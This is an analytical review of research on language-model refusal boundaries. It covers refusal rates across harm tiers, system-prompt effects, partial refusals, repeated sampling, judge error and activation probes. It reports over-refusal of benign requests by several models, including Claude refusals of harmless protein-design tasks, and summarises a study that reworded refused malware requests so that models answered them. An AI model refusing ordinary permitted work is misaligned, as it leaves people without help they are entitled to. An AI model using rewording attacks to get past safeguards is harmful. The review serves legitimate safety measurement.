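In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) built a set of 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, fraud and hate speech. Each topic has five levels of harmfulness, from plainly safe questions through edgy, borderline and likely harmful ones to clearly harmful instructions. Four models (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5.2 and versions 4 and 4.5 of Claude Sonnet) predicted whether they would refuse each request, then responded to it in a fresh conversation. Each request also had two paraphrases, so a model usually gave three responses per request.

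Refusal was 0.3% at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at level 4 ("likely harmful"), so requests that the labeller considered borderline were evidently far from the refusal boundary. The paper gives no rates for the other levels and doesn't specify which models these two rates describe. They probably don't hold for GPT-5.2, which refused some wordings and answered others for 75 requests. Only 50 requests were at level 4, so at least 25 of those 75 were at other levels.

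The models predicted their own behaviour well except on these mixed requests. The table shows how often each prediction was right.

| Share of wordings refused | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 69% |
| 20–40% | 75% | 78% | 66% | 56% |
| 60–80% | 75% | 79% | 69% | 67% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 99% |

The two middle rows cover requests where the model refused one or two of the three wordings, so always predicting the more common outcome for each request would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well, so it could barely predict which wordings it would refuse. The Claude models did slightly better. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer 3 times, which means it predicted that it would start refusing at a milder level than it actually did.

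Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and took this as a sign of fairly sharp transitions. But three answers to a request can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A request with an even chance of refusal would therefore never land in that band, and a quarter of the time all three answers would agree.

The number of mixed requests, those refused in some wordings but not others, is more informative. If every level 4 request had a 57% chance of refusal at each wording, about 37 of the 50 would be mixed. The Claude models had between 32 and 38 mixed requests across all levels. Those numbers fit either a gradual boundary or a sharp one with paraphrases of the same request falling on both sides.

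### Questions that clinicians rated

A set of 30 questions about suicide has better-founded risk levels, because clinicians rated the risk of answering each one. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* counted how often chatbots answered them directly. An indirect reply isn't always a refusal, since it may refer the person to a helpline. The chatbots answered nearly all low-risk questions directly. They answered high-risk questions directly 80% of the time through the programming interface that developers use and 48% of the time through the consumer apps. For very-high-risk questions, those shares fell to 25% and 5%.

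Refusal follows the order of the risk levels well here, but the averages can mislead. *Beyond Simulations* tested three GPT-5 models on the same 30 questions. GPT-5.1 answered directly 79% of the time at high risk and 14% at very high risk. Only six questions are in the top level, and GPT-5.1 answered one of them directly 81% of the time, so its rate on the other five must have been close to zero. The 14% therefore reflects one question on the wrong side of the boundary, rather than a slight willingness to answer all six.

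The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a similar pattern in chatbots' ratings of suicide risk, which matched clinicians' ratings at the extremes but not at intermediate levels. If a model ranks the middle cases differently from clinicians, its refusals will look erratic on the clinicians' scale even if they follow its own ranking exactly.

### Three tiers of biological risk

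In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the risk of a request while keeping the task the same. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. In one set, the requested protein binds to a human growth-factor receptor (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents (dual-use). In May 2026 they gave 19 models each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7.

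In the main run of 18 models, refusals rose from 20.0% to 33.6% to 41.8% across the tiers. Hardly any single model followed that gentle slope:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
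| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts less often than benign ones, which Weidener and colleagues consider inconsistent with sensitivity to risk. The evidence for a reversal is weak, though. Each rate comes from about 235 answers, so the 6-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the model answered each prompt five times. More notably, GPT-5.5's refusal rate didn't clearly rise from the benign tier to the borderline tier, while Grok's rose by 51 points on the same prompts.

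The type of task may explain part of this. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the prompts that asked for bioinformatics scripts, compared with 57% of those about predicting protein structures. The Claude models, by contrast, refused 35% of scripting prompts at the borderline tier and every prompt of the other seven types, so the 91.9% for Opus 4.5 is an average of very different rates. Even with harmless human proteins, their refusals ranged from 10% for predicting structures to 84% for designing enzymes and 100% for making proteins more stable.

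The tiers follow the organism or toxin involved rather than the harm that an answer could do. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be a treatment for it. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly sought harm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those, compared with 17% at the dual-use tier. Gemini's refusals therefore do depend on harm, even though its line in the table is flat. Most of its shift from answering to refusing probably happens beyond the most dangerous tier in the main test.

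The refusal rates for the Claude models may not reflect the models' own behaviour, because many of the refusals were blocks from Anthropic's service and not text that a model wrote. A separate filter could have its own cut-off, perhaps a much sharper one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) logs such blocks separately from the models' own refusals, and any study of a commercial model's boundary needs to do the same.

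### What a system prompt moves

The suicide questions drew different replies in the apps than through the programming interface, possibly because apps add their own system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested system prompts directly by varying them while keeping the requests the same. They wrote prompts for eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail.

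The criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more, averaged 0.55 when the system prompt stressed answering and 0.30 when it stressed refusing, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. More detailed instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 for vague ones to 0.36 for those that included a rule for uncertain cases. Sensitivity, or d′, hardly changed across the three levels of detail (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). Whether the prompt stressed answering or refusing did affect sensitivity, but much less consistently than it affected the criterion.

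We can translate this into a movement of the threshold. If the equal-variance formulas hold and d′ stays at 2.36, the refusal rates would be:

| System prompt stresses | Typical safe request | Request midway between | Typical unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 4% | 29% | 73% |
| Refusing | 7% | 38% | 81% |

The threshold moves by about 11% of the distance between a typical safe request and a typical unsafe one (the change in the criterion divided by d′, or 0.25/2.36). Because the requests were the same, an unchanged d′ also means that the spread σ of the fitted curve was unchanged. The system prompt seems to move the boundary without making it much sharper or more gradual.

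A d′ of 2.36 gives a rough upper limit on the boundary's width, slightly more than the distance between typical safe and unsafe requests. The actual width is probably smaller, because σ also includes differences among requests with the same label.

Eleven per cent is an average over fairly mild instructions, and some system prompts have a much larger effect. In a smaller test on 36 of their prompts, Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts, one of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. Across the four, refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points in the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points in the three models from other companies. The Claude models' rates could not vary much because these models already refused everything at the upper two tiers.

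Gupta and Tanwisuth's result is best supported for the ten open models, which received 850 requests each. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 each. The effect on the criterion was still larger when the analysis used the same 28 requests for every model. The labels are a weakness because a small Llama model judged each reply without seeing the request, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 replies. Most of the disagreements were about what counts as safe help.

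### Between refusing and answering

Safe help is hard to classify in any study that records only refusals and answers. For example, GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full opened with an apology and declined to give currents or battery types, then pointed to fire-safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers. A phrase matcher would count this as a refusal. Under Röttger and colleagues' scheme, it would probably be a partial refusal. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis, it would be safe help, and so a non-refusal.

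OpenAI trained GPT-5 to reply in this way. The company's earlier policy depended on whether a request sought advice for wrongdoing, while the newer one depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. GPT-5 can therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. As requests become more harmful, a model trained like this can remove detail from its answers long before it refuses anything, and a curve of refusal rates would not show most of that change.

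Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, they graded how harmful the unsafe replies were. Of o3's unsafe replies, 42.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

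Those percentages cover only unsafe replies, so they show that failures became milder but don't measure how common they were. The two models also differ in much besides safety training. Unsafe replies still became less severe in a comparison of two smaller models that differed only in that training. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

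Other companies' models also give many intermediate answers. Across all tiers in *RefusalBench*, 52.8% of replies complied fully and 15.8% complied partially, leaving out substantial parts or adding explicit caveats. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts, complied fully with 16% and complied partially with 64%, so its refusal rate alone doesn't show that most of its replies were partial answers. DeepSeek R1 never refused outright at that tier, but 36% of the time it complied only partially.

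How researchers count partial answers can decide whether two models differ at all. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares its own safety-training method with ordinary fine-tuning on benign prompts that look harmful:

| Training | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

The two models refuse 41% and 40% of the prompts if partial refusals count as refusals, and 40% and 30% if they don't. The partial refusals had a median length of 2,227 characters, close to the 2,787 of full answers and far longer than the 48 of full refusals.

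Whether partial refusals count as refusals also affects how accurately models seem to predict their own refusals. When Gondil stopped counting them, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89% to 57%, while Llama's barely changed because it rarely gave partial refusals. GPT-5.2's predictions had apparently counted "I can't do that, but I can do this" as a refusal.

A single scale from answering to refusing can combine how much a reply withholds with its tone. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates replies from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that also blocks safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation). The steps from 3 to 5 are partly about tone, so two replies could withhold the same information and still score differently.

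Less refusal doesn't always mean a better reply. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, where declining to engage can itself be a failure. Suppressing refusal inside the model made replies more engaged but didn't reliably make them less risky. Clinician-written instructions reduced both refusal and risk. Refusal and the safety of the reply are separate outcomes, so they need separate curves.

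### Searching near the boundary

Most test prompts are too easy to reveal much about a boundary. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that six recent models were close to perfect on the older over-refusal tests. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, therefore used activations to look for harder benign prompts:

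1. A language model wrote toxic prompts in seven languages and rewrote each one into benign prompts that still looked suspicious. A filter removed any that were still toxic.
2. For each language, the team picked 120 rewritten prompts that several models commonly refused.
3. In the target model, they computed a vector from the average activation for harmful prompts to the average for these commonly refused ones.
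4. They ranked the remaining prompts by how closely the move from toxic original to benign rewrite followed that vector, and kept the top 100 in each category.

The result is a set of 8,400 prompts. One asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights, and both Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B refused it. The table shows English refusal rates before and after the selection.

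| Model | Ordinary pool | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The three Llama 2 models look identical on the ordinary pool, but on the selected prompts the smallest refused nearly twice as often as the others.

It is less clear whether the selected prompts lie near the boundary. The vector points towards prompts that models had already refused, so picking similar prompts should produce more refusals wherever the boundary is. The ranking also uses only the direction of the move, not its length. Plots of the activations show the selected prompts between the harmful and benign clusters, but they keep only two dimensions, and the method assumes that a straight line separates the clusters.

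Training on these prompts helped only slightly, though it should help a good deal if they mark the place where training has most to fix. Refusals of the new test prompts fell from 32.6% to 31.8% in Llama 2 after training on selected prompts, compared with 32.3% after training on random ones. In Qwen2.5 they fell from 25.4% to 23.9%, compared with 24.7%. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different method, DCR, which adds a training stage before safety training to encourage a sharper boundary. It also notes that existing methods explain little about why models refuse harmless requests when their training labels were correct.

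### Levels are not distances

The jump from 0.3% to 57% in Gondil's study looks abrupt, but its sharpness depends on how far apart levels 3 and 4 are. A logistic curve through those two points has a boundary width of 0.72 times the distance between them. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, that could mean almost anything:

| Position of level 3 | Position of level 4 | Boundary width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
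| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The middle row comes from spacing the harm labels equally, but nothing in the labels "borderline" and "likely harmful" makes them one equal step apart. For this reason, none of the widths from these studies is reliable.

The levels may not fall on a single scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed the replies of 81 models to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and found that one dimension could not account for them. The split between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models over scripting tasks also suggests more than one scale, since each treats a different kind of request as more objectionable.

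Wording also changes along with harm. Gondil took the level 5 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of bluntly harmful instructions, so the step up to level 5 changes the style as well as the severity. The severity ladder in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* keeps the sentence frame nearly fixed, but some words still have to change. Weidener and colleagues matched their tiers for length and technical vocabulary, but the organism's name differs between tiers, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that keywords trigger the refusals.

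Comparisons that keep the requests fixed avoid most of these problems. The system prompt results need only a rough division into safe and unsafe requests. Comparing apps with programming interfaces, or one version of a model with another, needs no scale of harmfulness at all. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the boundary moved towards milder requests, whether the model or Anthropic's filter sets it. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts in *RefusalBench* that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them in the benign tier, and no prompt moved the other way.

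On the logit scale, Grok 4.20's refusal rate rose by 3.6 from benign to borderline requests and by 1.3 from borderline to dual-use, while GPT-5.4 Mini's rose by 1.4 at each step. Changing the spacing between the tiers could put either model's results on a straight line, but no single spacing could do so for both. So at least one of the two models doesn't respond evenly to whatever the tiers measure, however far apart they really are.

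## Does the same request always get the same answer?

Models consistently refuse or consistently answer most requests, but researchers who repeat prompts keep finding some that a model refuses on one attempt and answers on the next. These prompts are the most direct evidence of how wide the refusal boundary is, because using them doesn't require deciding how far apart two levels of harm are. If the boundary were graded, a model would refuse some prompts at rates between the 0% and 100% expected of a sharp boundary.

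### What repeated answers can show

If prompts are spread evenly along a continuum from 0 to 1, the share of prompts that a model refuses between 10% and 90% of the time equals the boundary width. For the earlier example curve with a slope of 20, that share is 22%.

Researchers don't see the true refusal rate, only a handful of answers. The simplest thing to count is prompts whose answers disagree, and that depends heavily on the number of repeats:

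| True refusal rate | Answers disagree in 3 tries | In 5 tries | In 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| 95% | 14% | 23% | 64% |
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 88% |
| 70% | 63% | 83% | >99% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | >99% |

Three answers miss most of the prompts that a model refuses 90% of the time. Twenty answers catch nearly all of them, but also flag many prompts that the model almost never answers. For evenly spread prompts and a logistic curve with slope k, the expected share of mixed prompts after n answers each is

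2 (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / k

With k = 20, the share of mixed prompts is 21% after five answers per prompt and 35% after twenty, although the boundary is the same. This share can therefore be compared between studies only if they repeated each prompt the same number of times.

Prompts can also get mixed answers when refusal switches abruptly. In the version of the toy model where the logit difference jumps from −3 to +3, the refusal rate jumps from 5% to 95%. If each prompt were sampled twenty times, 64% of prompts would get both refusals and compliant answers, even though no prompt has a refusal rate near one half. We therefore learn much more about the boundary from each prompt's refusal rate than from a count of prompts with exceptions.

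*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates failure rates by treating each answer as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. Most safety benchmarks take one to three answers per prompt, and Broadwater found that models with similar scores on these benchmarks could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. However, the failures include gibberish, so these rates don't directly measure how often a model answers a harmful request.

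### Seeds and temperatures

Larsen ran each of the 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of the four models, once for every combination of five random seeds and four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and the table shows the share of prompts whose replies received more than one label.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 settings |
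|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Most prompts got the same label all 20 times. Mixed outcomes were more common at higher temperatures, which fits the effect of temperature on the slope, but they increased less than the toy model predicts. In that model, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 makes the boundary 3.3 times as wide. The share of mixed prompts grew by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.9, or 1.1 to 2.4 after subtracting the share at temperature 0. Some of the disagreement among labels probably has nothing to do with temperature, and the prompts are unlikely to be spread evenly around the threshold.

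For the same reason, these shares don't measure how wide the boundary is. Every prompt came from a set of harmful requests, and the models refused 79% to 93% of the time, so many prompts probably lie far inside the refusal region. A set with more borderline requests would give higher shares for the same models.

The mixed outcomes were concentrated in certain topics. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if at least five of its 20 labels differ from the most common one. 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. These figures imply more unstable prompts than the paper reports for any one model, so I trust only the ranking. Copyright may be a special case because a small model that can't recall a passage might summarise it or invent one, and a judge could reasonably give such a reply any of the three labels.

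All four models are small by current standards. Larger commercial models also give mixed outcomes, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found them for only 2% to 15% of the refused prompts it retried, depending on the model.

### When the judge creates the middle

At temperature 0, which means greedy decoding, the share of mixed prompts should be zero, but it was 5% to 12%. Part of the reason is that software usually processes many requests together, and the order in which a chip adds up numbers can depend on the other requests in the batch. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. The rest of the reply then diverges.

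*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of replies were identical across repeated runs with greedy decoding, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. An experiment that finds 3% of prompts sometimes refused and sometimes not under greedy decoding has therefore found little beyond this background noise.

The judge can also add disagreement by labeling identical replies differently. Larsen checked this on prompts for which all five greedy replies were identical. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such prompts in Llama and 9 of 154 in Qwen 2.5. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's prompts, that would account for about 51 of the model's 81 mixed prompts at temperature 0. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

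Even an accurate judge can make a stable model look unstable. Suppose a model always refuses every prompt, and the judge mislabels 1% of replies at random. With 20 replies per prompt, 18% of the prompts would have at least one wrong label, which is almost exactly the share of mixed prompts in Gemma.

But random errors hardly ever produce an even split. If 1% of labels are wrong, the chance of five or more errors in 20 answers is about one in a million, yet between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable by Larsen's standard. Some of this instability depended on how the judge treated partial answers. Averaged over the four models, 10.2% of prompts were unstable with three labels, 5.3% if partial answers count as compliance, and 4.8% if they count as refusals. So about one in twenty of these harmful prompts got a substantial mix of refusals and compliance, whichever way partial answers are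 counted. This is fairly strong evidence against a true step, although the 20 answers combine four temperatures.

Real judges also make non-random errors. Two judges labelled the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and counting only the replies they agreed on reduced the share of mixed prompts from 26.8% to 17.5%. This may also remove some real variation, since judges disagree most about borderline replies. The errors can also be biased toward refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a human reader disagreed with the judges' consensus on 8 of 89 replies, and in 7 of those the judges had counted a compliant reply as a full or partial refusal. Such a bias would make consistently answered prompts look mixed but wouldn't affect consistently refused ones.

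### Small rewordings

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) varied the wording of prompts instead of repeating them. The study started with 65 requests that GPT-4o refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 refused, most of them related to malicious software, and made 25 variants of each. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But GPT-4o fully or partly answered at least one variant of 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

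Heverin summarises the variation with a measure called refusal boundary entropy. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of refusals, partial answers and full answers, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Entropy is 0 when every outcome is the same and 1.58 bits when the three outcomes are equally common. For all of GPT-4o's variants together, the outcome shares were 95.6%, 1.0% and 3.4%, which contribute 0.062, 0.066 and 0.165 bits, for a total of 0.293. GPT-4.1's total was 0.346 bits.

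The exceptions were concentrated in a minority of requests, which the totals alone don't show. If each of GPT-4o's variants had the same 4.4% chance of an exception, about 67% of the original requests would have had at least one among their 25 variants. Only 28% did, and those 18 requests had 71 exceptions in total, or about four each. GPT-4.1 was similar, with 32% instead of the expected 74%. Most requests were therefore well inside the refusal region, and a minority were near its edge. The median entropy of single requests was zero for both models, which is consistent with this.

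The type of content requested mattered more than the style of rewording. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 made any exceptions for malware code, but for ransom notes the exception rates were 16.0% and 24.0%, respectively. The groups may be very small, though, since four and six exceptions among the variants of a single request would give exactly those percentages.

The study ran each variant only once, so the 18 mixed requests can't establish that the boundary is graded. As with Gondil's paraphrases, a sharp boundary with some variants on each side would produce the same data. Some variants were also milder requests, for less detail or a more general answer, so answering them may have been reasonable. Repeating each variant 20 times would show whether individual variants have intermediate refusal rates.

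### Refusal rates and the refusal direction

If an intermediate refusal rate reflects a graded state inside the model, prompts that the model refuses more often should lie further along the refusal direction. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, provide some evidence that they do. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, and sorted the questions into those the model never refused, those it refused one to five times, and those it refused more than five times.

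At layer 11, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction rose from group to group, reaching 0.11 to 0.12 for questions that Llama refused more than half the time. Benign questions scored about 0.03 and a reference set of harmful prompts about 0.34, so the mostly refused questions were only about a quarter of the way from the benign level to the harmful one. Llama almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the similarity fell to about 0.04 in every group, so the similarity depends on more than the topic.

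This is what we'd expect if refusal becomes gradually more likely as the activation moves along the direction. But the results are group averages, and the middle group could mix questions with a strong signal and questions with none. We would need to plot the individual questions to check. In Qwen3-8B the order was the same, but the differences were small and noisy.

### A chance that settles during reasoning

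Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. Whether a model refuses might be determined before the trace starts, or it might depend on what the trace contains. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, plus 500 more borderline ones for this part of the study. For each prompt, they generated five traces, then five answers from each trace, all at a temperature of 0.6. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

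They then compared how much the scores varied among all 25 answers to a prompt and among the five answers from a single trace. The table gives the average standard deviations.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

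The second column would be lower even if the trace made no difference, because five answers usually show less variation than 25. I calculate that this effect alone would lower the standard deviation by about 12% for a prompt with an even chance of refusal, and by half for a prompt that the model answers one time in 25. The averages for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is much too large for this effect to explain.

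Individual prompts provide more convincing evidence. In each of the two models they examined more closely, Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts whose scores varied widely overall but hardly at all within a trace. One is a request for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. When they sampled ten answers from each of GPT-OSS-20B's five traces, the average scores were 1.00, 0.95, 0, 0 and 0. The model has perhaps a 60% chance of refusing this request before it starts reasoning, but once the trace is complete, it either almost always refuses or almost always complies.

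So a prompt can have an intermediate chance of refusal, even though the model almost always refuses or almost always complies once its reasoning is written. The opening token has the same effect in the toy model, where it turns a 60% chance into a definite outcome. Sampling 50 answers from five reasoning traces therefore gives little more information about this prompt than sampling five answers would. The standard error of the prompt's estimated refusal rate is about 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 independent answers.

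The team cut traces off after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut to find where the outcome settles. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared within the first few sentences, and often after the first. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations. Other openings left the outcome undecided, with averages around 0.4 to 0.6. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation fell more gradually over the whole trace.

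DeepSeek's model learned from another model's traces, while GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies. This difference in training may not explain the contrast, because the models also differ in size. These prompts were also chosen because the trace mattered. For many other prompts, especially in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, the model refused all 25 times.

### A late drop in the refusal signal

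Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the activations of reasoning models, and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed marker that closes the reasoning. In models that refused reliably, the score fell little or not at all.

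Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse and then suppress that intention, but the high score in the middle of the trace may not show this. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones, so it could partly be detecting harmful content, which the model may represent separately from refusal. If so, the models would recognise the harm throughout, and the drop would show only that they are about to comply.

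There is better evidence that something at this point suppresses refusal. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful replies to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows both a drop at the end and outcomes that settle in the first sentence. The closing tokens probably reflect what the earlier text has already determined, since new answers sampled from a finished trace mostly agree.

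Whether the refusal boundary is sharp or gradual depends on what happens as requests become more harmful. A sudden drop from one token to the next doesn't show that the boundary is sharp, because the size of the drop could still change gradually from one request to the next. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the probability of a refusal token builds up gradually over the layers of the network, but the boundary could still be sharp.

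### Clear-cut prompts hide the middle

Many studies remove mixed prompts before analysis. To calculate refusal directions, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only prompts for which at least 80% of the 25 answers scored below 0.2 or at least 80% scored above 0.8. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all their models behaved as intended. A clean contrast gives a better estimate of the direction, but a plot of the remaining activations can show two separate clusters only because the researchers removed whatever lay between them.

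Choosing clear cases in advance has the same effect. On the example curve with a slope of 20 and a threshold of 0.5, a request at 0.3 has a 2% chance of refusal and one at 0.7 has a 98% chance. If a test set has no requests between those points, every prompt will look almost perfectly consistent, even though the boundary is 0.22 wide. Researchers could avoid this with little extra work by setting the mixed prompts aside and later checking whether their activations fall between the two clusters.

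### Searching for half-and-half prompts

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, do the opposite and look specifically for prompts on which a model passes about half the time. In the two categories that concern refusal, passing means refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one that looks harmful. Their method starts from a pool of basic requests and combines them with features that make them harder. It samples the model's answers to each new prompt, estimates the pass rate p, and gives the prompt a reward of

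r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.4 at 20% or 80%, and 0 when the model always passes or always fails. The search then favours the requests and features that have earned high rewards.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on nine open models, aiming for 50 such prompts per model in each category. They then tested the prompts on all nine models, with 40 answers per model, and fitted a curve to predict each model's pass rate. For benign prompts, each model's average predicted pass rate on its own set was between 48% and 61%. For harmful prompts, it was between 47% and 63% in seven models, but 71% and 83% in the other two. The search therefore mostly found prompts that pass about half the time, which would not exist if refusal were a true step and the judge were accurate.

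The results don't show how common such prompts are, because the search covers millions of possible combinations and could find 50 half-and-half prompts even if they were extremely rare. They don't give a boundary width either. The fitted curve is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the prompt's difficulty. The slope is fixed at 1, so on this scale every model has a 10–90% width of 4.39. The method can show that one model's threshold is higher than another's, but to compare sharpness, researchers would need to place the prompts on a separate scale of harm.

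The search is also unusually vulnerable to judge error. Suppose a model gives the same cautious, partly helpful answer to a prompt every time, and the judge labels it a refusal half the time. The pass rate is 50% and the reward is 1, even though the model is consistent. A search for prompts with a 50% pass rate will therefore collect those whose answers the judge labels inconsistently, along with those on which the model really varies. Repeating the trials doesn't help, because the judge will be just as inconsistent on the next 40 answers. Labelling each reply several times would reveal the problem, as would having people read a sample of the replies to each selected prompt.

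## Does refusal depend on what came before?

Most of the experiments so far sent each prompt in a fresh conversation. In ordinary use, a request often comes after others that the model has answered or refused. If those earlier turns change the refusal threshold, a curve measured in fresh conversations applies only to the first request of a chat.

### Why fresh conversations cannot show hysteresis

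A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as its current input. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling. Refusal would show hysteresis if a model answered a request at 0.5 on the continuum after a run of milder requests but refused the same request after a run of more harmful ones.

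The thermostat needs some record of its current state, but a language model keeps none between conversations. Its weights don't change while people use it, so its output probabilities depend only on the text it receives. If a researcher sends the request at 0.5 in a new conversation, the probabilities are the same whether the previous conversation contained the request at 0.4 or the one at 0.6. Ascending and descending series must therefore have the same underlying curve if each prompt starts a new conversation.

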